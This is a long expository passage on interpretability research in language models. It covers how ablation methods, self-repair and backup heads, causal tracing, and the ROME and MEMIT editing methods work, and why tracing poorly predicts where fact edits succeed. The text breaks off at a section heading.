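When researchers ablate one part of a trained language model, later parts often make up for much of what the ablation removes. A zebrafish embryo with a mutated gene can compensate by making more of other proteins, but a trained model has no comparable way to adjust, because its weights stay the same. Researchers still disagree about why the later parts compensate.

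Most of this research concerns attention heads. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head copies information from certain earlier tokens and adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can ablate one head and leave the others in place.

### What replaces the missing output

Later layers always receive some value from an ablated component, so researchers have to choose one. The three common choices answer different questions:

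- *Zero ablation* shows how the model performs if the component adds nothing.
- *Mean ablation*, which uses the average output over a set of inputs, shows how the model performs if the component's output no longer depends on the text.
- *Resample ablation* uses the component's output on a different input, and researchers usually average the results over several such inputs. It shows how the model performs if the component responds to the wrong text.

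Suppose a neuron, a single unit in an MLP layer, has an output of 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, and that a higher output makes the model more likely to answer "true". When the input is a true statement, mean ablation sets the neuron's output to 4, which favours neither answer. Resampling from a false statement sets it to 3, which favours the wrong answer. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which favours "false" more strongly than any false statement does. When the input is a false statement, zero ablation pushes the model towards the right answer.

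Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, avoided replacing a part's output with zeros because later components may rely on its average output as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with that average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this removes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If a head supplies a name on every input, its average output still indicates that there is a name, but not which one. Some researchers check whether the choice of method matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports experiments with zero ablation and repeats the main ones with mean ablation.

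An average can also be a value the component never produces. If the output is always either +1 or −1, for example, the average may be close to 0. Resampling avoids this problem, but the new value may conflict with the outputs of other components. One head may supply the name "Alice" while the others supply information about Mary, a combination that later layers may never have received in training.

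Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the harm from losing a component's information (deletion) from the harm done by a misleading replacement (spoofing). To reduce spoofing, they replaced the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They tested this in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. For the median component, their method did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. All four methods remove everything the component's output reveals about the input, so most of the damage from the usual three came from the replacement value. These three methods can therefore make a component look much more important than it is.

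### Direct and total effects

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because later layers respond to the change. The *total effect* of an ablation is the change in the answer's score after they have responded. The *direct effect* is the change if every other component's output stays at its original value. It measures the component's own contribution to the answer, since each component simply adds its output to the residual stream. The two are related by

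$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{response of the rest of the model}$$

Suppose that a head contributes 3 units to the right answer's score, and that the contribution of later heads rises by 2 when researchers remove it. The direct effect is −3 and the response is +2, so the ablation shows a loss of only 1. This can happen in two quite different ways:

| | Ablated head | Later heads | Score |
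|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, before ablation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, after ablation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counterweight, before ablation | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Counterweight, after ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a head is removed, backup heads take over part of its work. Counterweights were already lowering the score before the removal, and they stop once the head's output is gone. With counterweights, no part replaces the missing head, and a drop of 1 in the final score correctly measures the difference the head made.

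A component can also have a large total effect but hardly any direct effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this in the early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. Those layers contributed almost nothing directly to the answer, but ablating them did a lot of damage because later layers depended on their output.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed compensation in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues studied how the model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the margin between its scores for the right name, "Mary", and the wrong one, "John". Three heads, which they called name movers, copied the right name to the output. But when they ablated all three, the margin fell by only 5 per cent.

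Other heads had begun to contribute more, and the team called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the ablation. The team suspected that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them.

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation even in a model trained without dropout, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, when they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

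Late MLP layers also responded. They normally lowered the score of the leading answer, and did so less when an attention layer that supported that answer was missing. The image of the Hydra doesn't fit this counterbalancing well. In the middle layers, the two kinds of response together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of an ablation accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the response, and almost all of that response came from the MLP layers.

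### Suppression, rescaling and unfinished work

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one counterweight head in GPT-2 small does. If earlier layers favour a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes "love" less likely, which helps the model predict "war". In the task with Mary and John, it lowers the score of the right name, but it does so less when researchers ablate the name movers, because there is less to suppress. This head and a similar one, which work differently from the backup heads, accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair in that task.

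In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text rather than narrow tasks. For many heads in later layers, the components that followed compensated for the loss, which is called self-repair. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that a single clear mechanism explains self-repair.

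One mechanism they identified requires no other component to change its output. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by the new number, $S'$, magnifies everything that remains. If the right answer has a score of $z$ and the head contributed $d$ of it, the change in the score is

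$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z - \frac{S}{S'}\, d$$

If a head contributes $d = 1$ to a score of $z = 20$, and removing it rescales the remainder by $S/S' = 1.02$, the score falls by 0.62 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they considered this figure rough. Small groups of neurons in the last MLP layer, many of them counterweights, also accounted for much of the compensation.

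More speculatively, they suggested that many layers improve on the model's current guess by doing whatever remains undone. If an early head failed to copy a name, a later head that could do the same job would do it. As support, they noted that the backup heads also copy names in some ordinary text. These heads also copied names in the task with Mary and John when they received the residual stream from the point where the name movers normally read it. However, some other kinds of head do not seem to show self-repair.

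### Does a backup switch on?

Much of what looks like repair may come from processes that also run in the intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. In five of seven model families, many layers partly reversed the previous layer's contribution. The cosine similarity of neighbouring contributions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. Ablating a layer in these models should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads there.

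Interactions like these make it risky to add up the effects of single ablations. *Accordion* (2026) describes a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second run of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time increased the prediction error by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat (a unit of information) per token. Removing all three together increased it by only 8.07. For layers 7, 11 and 15, which are further apart, the corresponding figures were 16.32 and 16.49. These results show that neighbouring layers interact but do not identify the mechanism.

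If a part has a backup, removing both should do more damage than the two separate removals combined. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found this in GPT-2 small, where ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To find backups, the team ablated each of the remaining heads twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best of the standard measures they took from the intact model.

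They also tested whether the backups' response kept the answer right. Removing the name movers reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team held the backups' outputs at their original values, the margin fell by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the response sustains the behaviour. Gong and colleagues call the backups "dormant", but as a group they already contributed 0.57 before the removal.

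Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, reject the idea that backups switch on after damage. They studied four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between "true" and "false". Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, the team varied its strength, $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement). Within this range, they described the contribution $E$ of a later unit by a straight line:

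$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

The team fitted straight lines to the results at 1, 0 and −1, and these predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. A unit that switched on only after serious damage would instead give a flat line and then a rise. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably. Of those 68, 52 had a negative $\gamma$, so their contribution rose as the signal weakened, and the team called them counterweights. The other 16 passed the signal on.

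With the usual ablations, researchers do not choose the value of $\lambda$. Zero ablation of the neuron with outputs of 5 and 3 gives a true statement a $\lambda$ of −4, far beyond a complete reversal. The amount of self-repair researchers observe therefore depends partly on how far their ablation pushes the signal.

The straight line may also reconcile the two accounts. If $b$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is −1.5, a unit contributes 0.5 in the intact model and 2 when the signal is neutral. Researchers who compared only those two states could think that a backup had switched on, even though the unit followed the same rule in both. Gong and colleagues likewise found that the backups' contribution grew as they removed more of the name movers.

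Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair has a single explanation, but their evidence is too narrow to support that. Most of it comes from one kind of true-or-false judgement, and they selected units connected with words for truth or falsehood. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. They also attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The difference may come from the method, since reversing a signal does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas removing a head usually does.

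### Fixed weights and growing animals

In an ablated model, later components apply their usual weights to a changed input. Explaining the results of these experiments does not require a process that detects and fixes damage, though the name "self-repair" suggests one.

A model trained without a component would be a closer parallel to an animal that grows up without a gene. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) warns that removing a component after training is not equivalent to training without it. A model that never had the component could learn to perform the same function with other parts, so ablation after training shows only how much the trained model depends on that component.

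It is still unclear why training produces these responses, since a model in normal use never loses a head. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would favour networks that can compensate for the loss. Copy suppression suggests a simpler explanation for some of the compensation, which may be a side effect of a mechanism that improves predictions in ordinary text.

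Rushing and Nanda think ablation is still useful for finding important components despite self-repair. A few components matter far more than the rest and usually stand out even when the model compensates for part of their loss. But this can fail on a narrow task, as it did with the name movers. A researcher who saw only the 5 per cent drop might have concluded that these heads had little to do with choosing "Mary", although they contributed most directly to that answer.

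## How causal tracing assigns a fact to a layer

In causal tracing, researchers damage a model's input, which disturbs most of what follows, and then restore one part of the model to see whether the right answer comes back. This reverses the order of an ablation experiment, which starts with a working model and disables one part. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and used it to argue that GPT models store facts in their middle MLP layers. Researchers still use it. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes it as the first stage of locate-then-edit, in which researchers use evidence about where a model stores a fact to choose which weights to change.

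### Three runs of one sentence

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a good model continues with "Seattle". To trace this fact, researchers run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers save its internal state at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", as these enter the first layer. The rest of the prompt still asks for a city, but the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
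3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the state at one token and one layer with the state they saved from the clean run. The later layers then work from this clean state and from all the corrupted ones around it.

The restored state can be the whole residual stream vector at that point, or only the output of the attention or MLP layer. Researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer and plot the results as a grid.

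Let $s$ be the subject, $\tilde{s}$ the subject with noise, $r$ the rest of the prompt, $o$ the right answer and $v_{t,l}$ the clean state at token $t$ and layer $l$. The tracing effect of that state is

$$\text{TE}(t,l) = p(o \mid \tilde{s}, r, v_{t,l}) - p(o \mid \tilde{s}, r)$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) includes a trace of the Space Needle sentence. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring a state raised the corrupted run's probability to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.499. Researchers often divide the effect by the drop in probability that the noise caused, here 0.922, which would give a recovery of 54 per cent.

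### What a restoration can show

Causal tracing resembles rescue experiments in genetics, in which researchers restore a working copy of the one gene a mutant lacks. In causal tracing, however, the noise changes nearly every state that depends on the subject, and researchers restore only a few of them. If the original answer returns, the restored states were sufficient to recover it in that corrupted run, with the rest of the prompt left unchanged, but the intact model may not need those states at all.

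Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference between causal tracing and ablation with two small circuits. In the first, component C gives the right answer only if A and B both work. Noise disables both, so restoring only one of them does not bring back the answer. Causal tracing would therefore miss A and B, although the model needs both. In the second, C needs only one of them. Restoring either one brings back the answer, so causal tracing would find both, although the intact model could lose either one and still answer correctly. An ablation experiment that removed one component at a time would find A and B in the first circuit and miss them in the second.

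Because the residual stream is a running sum, restoring it at layer 15 also restores everything that the layers up to that point have added at that token. In the extreme case, restoring the final state at the last token always recovers the answer completely, because the model computes its prediction from that state, but this doesn't show that the model stores its facts there.

One would expect a peak in the middle layers at the last token of the subject even if the model retrieved "Seattle" somewhere else. The model splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the last token of "Space Needle" is "le". Restoring the clean state of "le" in the first layers helps little, because the model has not yet combined it with "Space" and "Need", which are still corrupted. Restoring it in the last layers is too late, because later tokens have already received information from the corrupted subject. In the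 middle layers, the state at "le" can contain the full name and still influence the answer.

### The traces of GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They collected 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, and corrupted each one ten times with different noise. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0 per cent to 8.47 per cent, a loss that they put at 18.6 percentage points. These were the highest average tracing effects (layer numbers start at 0):

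| Restored part | Token | Layer | Average effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole state | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten neighbouring MLP outputs | Last of the subject | Centred on 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | Last of the subject | – | 1.6 |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | Last of the prompt | Centred on 32 | 8.0 |

Strong effects at the end of the prompt were expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was the strong effects at the end of the subject, where MLP layers seemed to matter much more than attention.

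Because a layer's state includes the contributions of every earlier layer, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" uses a further test to isolate the effect of the MLP layers. The test restores a state at the subject's last token as before, but holds the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then have almost no effect, while states in higher layers keep most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produces no such change. A clean early state therefore needs the middle MLP layers to restore the correct answer.

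This is better evidence for the MLP layers than the peak alone. But the frozen layers still add outputs computed from the garbled name, so some of the lost effect may come from that interference, not only from losing their normal contribution. Li and Janson's distinction between deleting information and supplying misleading information applies here too.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers receive a vector identifying the subject and add what the model knows about it. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. This proposal places a fact in the middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token. It fitted earlier research that had interpreted MLP layers as memories. They also conjectured that the model could store any fact equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers. If so, a peak at layer 17 identifies the middle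 of a usable range, and layer 17 itself may not be special.

Researchers have also found this pattern in other models. Meng and colleagues found it in smaller versions of GPT-2 and in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 6 and 20 billion parameters, though the peak layer varied and early attention mattered more in the two larger models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found it in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order and can use the text on both sides of the subject. The peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out, even when the researchers compared facts that the models predicted with equal confidence.

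### Averages and single facts

Results vary a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. For a typical GPT-2 XL prompt, its best window of ten MLP layers raised the probability of the right answer to 23.6 per cent, close to the original level. The single best position for all 1,000 prompts raised it to only 15.0 per cent. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements exaggerates the first figure, but individual traces also peak in different places.

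The decisive token is sometimes not the last token of the subject. When GPT-2 XL recalled who made Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" made little difference. The model's answer for where Madame de Montesson died seemed to be a guess based mainly on the word "Madame".

The layer with the largest effect also varies from fact to fact. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, and for many of them the effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that researchers usually edit. An average over many facts can have a clear peak in the middle layers even though a large share of the facts peak elsewhere.

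### ROME and the MLP layer as a memory

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that changes a model's weights. ROME treats the second of an MLP layer's two matrices, $W$, as a memory that pairs keys with values. A key $k$ is the vector that $W$ receives at the subject's last token, and the value $v = Wk$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream. On this view, the key for "Space Needle" identifies the tower, and the value contains facts about it, such as its city.

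To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the key $k_*$ by averaging the vectors that $W$ receives at the end of "Space Needle" in several short texts with random beginnings.
2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes "Paris" highly probable when the layer outputs it at that token. A penalty discourages values that would change how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
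3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $Wk_*$ is the old value, so $v_* - Wk_*$ is the change the edit must make. The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are existing keys, measures how large those keys are along each direction. The researchers estimated it from 100,000 keys the model produced while processing Wikipedia text. $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of $C$, and $\top$ turns a column into a row. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that $\hat{W}k_*$ equals $v_*$. $\Lambda$ is a column, and multiplying it by a row gives a rank-one matrix, meaning one whose rows are all multiples of the same row.

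Suppose that keys have two components and values only one, that $W = (2, 1)$ and that $k_* = (1, 1)$. The old value is then 3, and the new one should be 6. If existing keys mostly use the first component, $C$ might have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (1/9, 1)$, the denominator is 10/9 and $\Lambda = 3 \div (10/9) = 2.7$. The edit adds (0.3, 2.7) to $W$, giving (2.3, 3.7), which produces 6. The value of another key, (1, 0), rises only from 2 to 2.3. Adding 1.5 to each component of $W$ would also have produced 6, but would have raised that key's value to 3.5.

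The algebra works for any layer's $W$, whether or not that matrix held the old fact, so it can't be used to choose the layer. For GPT-2 XL, the researchers chose layer 18 for every fact because it was near the centre of the average MLP effect and near the point where freezing the MLP layers stopped making much difference.

The researchers tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they had built for the purpose. In almost every case, the edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts. Edits at about layer 18 carried over best to new wordings. The researchers took this agreement with the causal tracing results as confirmation, but later work found that the trace of an individual fact is a poor guide to where editing that fact works.

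ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed a successor, MEMIT, that can change thousands at once by spreading the edits over several layers. In GPT-J they used layers 3 to 8, because the freezing test suggested that the MLP layers mattered up to about layer 8. MEMIT first finds the state $z$ that the subject's last token should have at the top layer of this range, $L$. It then edits the layers from the bottom up, and layer $l$ supplies

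$$r_l = \frac{z - h_L}{L - l + 1}$$

where $h_L$ is the state at layer $L$ after the edits so far. The first of the six layers supplies a sixth of the change, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on, so each contributes about equally. The researchers chose equal shares to keep the change to each layer small. This is no evidence that the model had spread the original fact evenly.

### Noise, metrics and windows

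The effect that causal tracing finds at each layer depends on how researchers corrupt the subject. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, using 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL. The effect of the MLP layers had a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with swapped subjects. Across various window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

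The researchers suspect that noise breaks the model's mechanisms by pushing it into states it never encountered in training. Their tentative evidence comes from the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Normally the name movers give 58 per cent of their attention to the right name. When the researchers added noise to the repeated name, the name movers gave 26 per cent to the right name and 21 per cent to the wrong one. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers recovered the full margin between the two names after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

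The two corruptions also remove different information. After a swap, the prompt is still about a famous landmark, so the restored state only has to supply what distinguishes one landmark from the other. Noise also removes the information that the prompt is about a landmark. The peak after noise may therefore be real even if the peak after a swap is weaker, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim otherwise. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping produced a sharper peak than noise did.

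The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues set its standard deviation to three times that of the model's token vectors. A third as much noise barely affected the answer, so there was little to restore. The pattern in their traces held under several other changes, such as noise with a different distribution and noise on the token after the subject.

A second choice is how to measure recovery. Zhang and Nanda compared the probability of the right answer with the margin between its score and that of a wrong answer. For each measure, they divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens:

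| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using score margin |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

By probability, the last token matters most under either corruption. With noise and the score margin, the middle tokens matter more.

Measuring effects in probability can exaggerate a peak. If a model has only two possible answers and the right one leads by a margin of $m$, the right answer's probability is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. If noise reduces the margin to −4, the probability is 0.02. Restoring one state raises the margin by 2 and the probability to 0.12. Restoring another instead raises the margin by 4 and the probability to 0.50. The second state has twice the effect on the margin but nearly five times the effect on the probability.

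A third choice is how many layers to restore at once. Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs ten layers at a time because restoring a single one generally had a negligible effect, and Park and Jo used windows for the same reason. A window of ten covers about a fifth of the layers in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window with the sum of the effects of restoring its layers one by one. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

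The curve that relates margin to probability can produce some of this inflation. If two layers each raise the margin from −4 by 2, their separate increases in probability add up to 0.20, but restoring both together increases it by 0.48. Zhang and Nanda suggest two other causes. Restoring neighbouring layers may stop corrupted information from passing between them, or the layers may do something together that none of them can do alone. In either case the effect belongs to the whole window, and plotting it at the central layer makes its location look more precise than it is.

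### One fact in several wordings

If a model stored a fact in one layer, rewording the prompt should not move the peak much. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, tried this in GPT-2 XL with a tool they had built for exploring knowledge edits:

| Prompt | Right answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | Paris | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | Paris | 12 |
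| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | Paris | 20 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | Seattle | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | Seattle | 14 |

The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so later words cannot affect its states at those tokens. In the clean runs, the MLP layers therefore performed the same computation at "Tower" in both prompts. If both peaks were at the subject, as they usually are, the move from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how the model used the information at later words or from a difference in the random noise, not from looking the fact up in a different layer.

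Benz and colleagues examined only a few facts and note that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model. Their examples are a reason to doubt that tracing can identify the single layer that ROME requires, but they are compatible with a broader claim about the middle layers.

### From a restored state to a stored fact

Researchers still move quickly from tracing to storage. Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, traced facts in a model that answers spoken prompts, restoring windows of up to nine layers. They treated the layers with high average effects as "primary storage sites" and edited them. To get from "restoring this state revives the answer" to "these weights store the fact", one has to accept six further claims:

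1. *The state revives the answer because it carries information about this particular fact.* Researchers have tested this, with good results in at least one model. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied models in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. In Qwen3-30B, restoring one expert's contribution raised the right answer's margin by 0.46. A contribution taken from a different fact lowered it by 0.03.

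2. *The intact model relies on that state.* Restoration cannot establish this, but researchers have partly tested it in other ways. Park and Jo also disabled MLP layers directly, and the effects were concentrated in the same early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token.

3. *The effect belongs to the named part and not to a larger group.* Researchers have tested this, and it often fails. The expert in Qwen3-30B was one of eight active in its layer and accounted for only about half of that layer's average effect. In another model, Mixtral, the expert that Lu and colleagues had selected did less than the other active one, and the evidence pointed only to the pair. They state that their effects "do not identify knowledge storage".

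4. *The location is the same for different facts and wordings.* Tests support this for a broad region in many common facts, but not for a single layer. Some knowledge has no stable location even in this loose sense. When the authors of prompts about the current year varied the examples in them, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports, tracing found no consistent layer or token.

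5. *The MLP layers at that location supply the answer, and do not merely identify the subject.* Causal tracing does not test this. Suppose that in one model the middle MLP layers add "Seattle" when they receive "Space Needle". In another, they only combine the tokens into a representation of the tower, and a later layer looks up its city. Noise on the subject prevents both models from answering, and restoring the middle MLP outputs revives "Seattle" in both. The tracing effect could be the same size in each.

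6. *The information comes from the weights of those layers.* Causal tracing does not test this either, because it changes states and leaves the weights alone. What an MLP layer adds depends on $W$, but also on the key, which earlier weights help to produce, and its effect on the answer depends on how later layers respond. ROME does change $W$, so it tests whether a new $W$ can produce a new answer. That could be true even if the old answer came from somewhere else.

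## Whether tracing predicts where an edit works

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between a fact's trace and the layers where ROME could change the fact. If the model stored each fact in the MLP layers with the largest tracing effect, editing those layers' weights should have been the best way to change it.

### 652 facts at nine layers

The team took about a tenth of the CounterFact dataset and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, because a fact the model has not stored cannot be located. One CounterFact prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the right answer is "Spain". To trace a fact, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token. Then they used ROME to edit a single layer so that the model would give a false answer, such as "Sweden". They tried layers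 1, 5, 6 (the usual choice for GPT-J), 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28.

They measured success mainly by the rewrite score, which is the gain in the false answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible gain:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5, and one that makes it certain scores 1.

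The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and how easily it could be edited there was −0.13. Facts with a large effect were therefore, if anything, slightly harder to edit, whereas they should have been easier if tracing predicted editing. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

The team also pooled the edits from different layers and asked how well one could predict the rewrite score from the layer, the tracing effect or both. The measure, R², is the share of the variance in the scores that the prediction accounts for:

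| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

The prediction from the layer alone is the average score at that layer, the same for every fact. Adding each fact's own trace improved the prediction by 0.1 percentage points.

### A ceiling and a layer that fails

ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. Tiny differences in score can still produce a strong correlation, but when nearly all edits succeed, those differences may be little more than noise. The team had tuned the editing methods to keep scores at or below 99 per cent, because the scores could easily go higher. The correlation of −0.13 is therefore weak evidence that a large tracing effect makes a fact harder to edit.

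The R² of 0.947 is also less informative than it looks, because most of it probably comes from the failure of edits to the last layer. The published prediction errors imply that the variance of all the scores was about 0.10. Suppose ROME averaged 0.98 at eight layers and 0 at the ninth. The gap between the ninth layer and the others would by itself produce a variance of

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{8}{9} \times 0.98^2 \approx 0.095$$

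or about 94 per cent of the total. The high R² therefore doesn't show that it matters much whether one edits layer 5 or layer 17.

Edits to the last layer probably fail for a reason unrelated to where the model stored the fact. ROME writes the new information at the subject's last token, but the model predicts the answer at the end of the prompt. No attention layer follows the last MLP layer to carry the information from one token to the other.

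Despite the ceiling on rewrite scores, the results count against the assumption that an edit works only where the model stores the fact. If that were true, facts with little tracing effect at layer 6 should have resisted editing there. Many facts had their largest tracing effect well outside the layers that researchers usually edit, yet ROME could change nearly all of them at layer 6. Tracing may still find the layers where an edit is easiest or does the least damage, but the rewrite score is a poor test of this because ROME almost always succeeds.

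### Measures with more room to vary

Hase and colleagues also used methods that succeeded less consistently. In one, fine-tuning, they trained a layer's weights on the false answer but limited how far each weight could move. When they fine-tuned one layer, the choice of layer accounted for 75.6 per cent of the variance in the rewrite score, and tracing explained only 0.2 points of the remaining 24.4. They also fine-tuned five neighbouring layers, to match the five they restored in tracing, and tracing again added 0.2 points. With MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, the choice of layer accounted for 67.7 per cent and tracing added 0.1 points. These results are better evidence than the ROME correlation that individual traces do little to predict how well an edit works, because scores varied more among edits to the same layer than they did with ROME.

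The layer also explained less of the variance in other measures of success. For ROME, it accounted for 27.9 per cent of the variance in the paraphrase score, which measures whether the false answer carries over to reworded prompts. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3 per cent. But R² does not show whether a larger tracing effect goes with better or worse edits. When the team averaged all their main measures into an overall score, its correlation with the tracing effect was somewhat negative at most layers, so a larger effect at a layer, if anything, predicted a slightly worse edit there.

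The third main measure, the neighbourhood score, is high if an edit leaves the model's answers about similar subjects unchanged. For example, an edit that relocates one Spanish university to Sweden should not change the model's answers about where other places in Spain are. The layer accounted for only 1.1 per cent of the variance in this score, and the layer and tracing together for 1.5 per cent. The choice of layer therefore matters far more than the trace on some measures of success but not on others.

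One objection is that models spread each fact over so many layers that an edit to any of them affects part of it. To test this, the team selected the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing alone explained 2.0 per cent of the variance in ROME's rewrite score. The choice of layer to edit explained 92.7 per cent, and adding tracing raised that by 0.2 points. This only partly answers the objection, because ROME's scores were probably near the ceiling for these facts too.

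The result also held with GPT-2 XL, on the ZSRE dataset of questions, when they used only the tracing effect at the subject's last token, where ROME makes its edit, and when they restored ten layers instead of five. They then replaced tracing with ablation. They set the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero in five layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability was lost. The ablation effects did not predict where ROME would work either, so the problem is not limited to methods that use noise and restoration.

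### Four altered editing tasks

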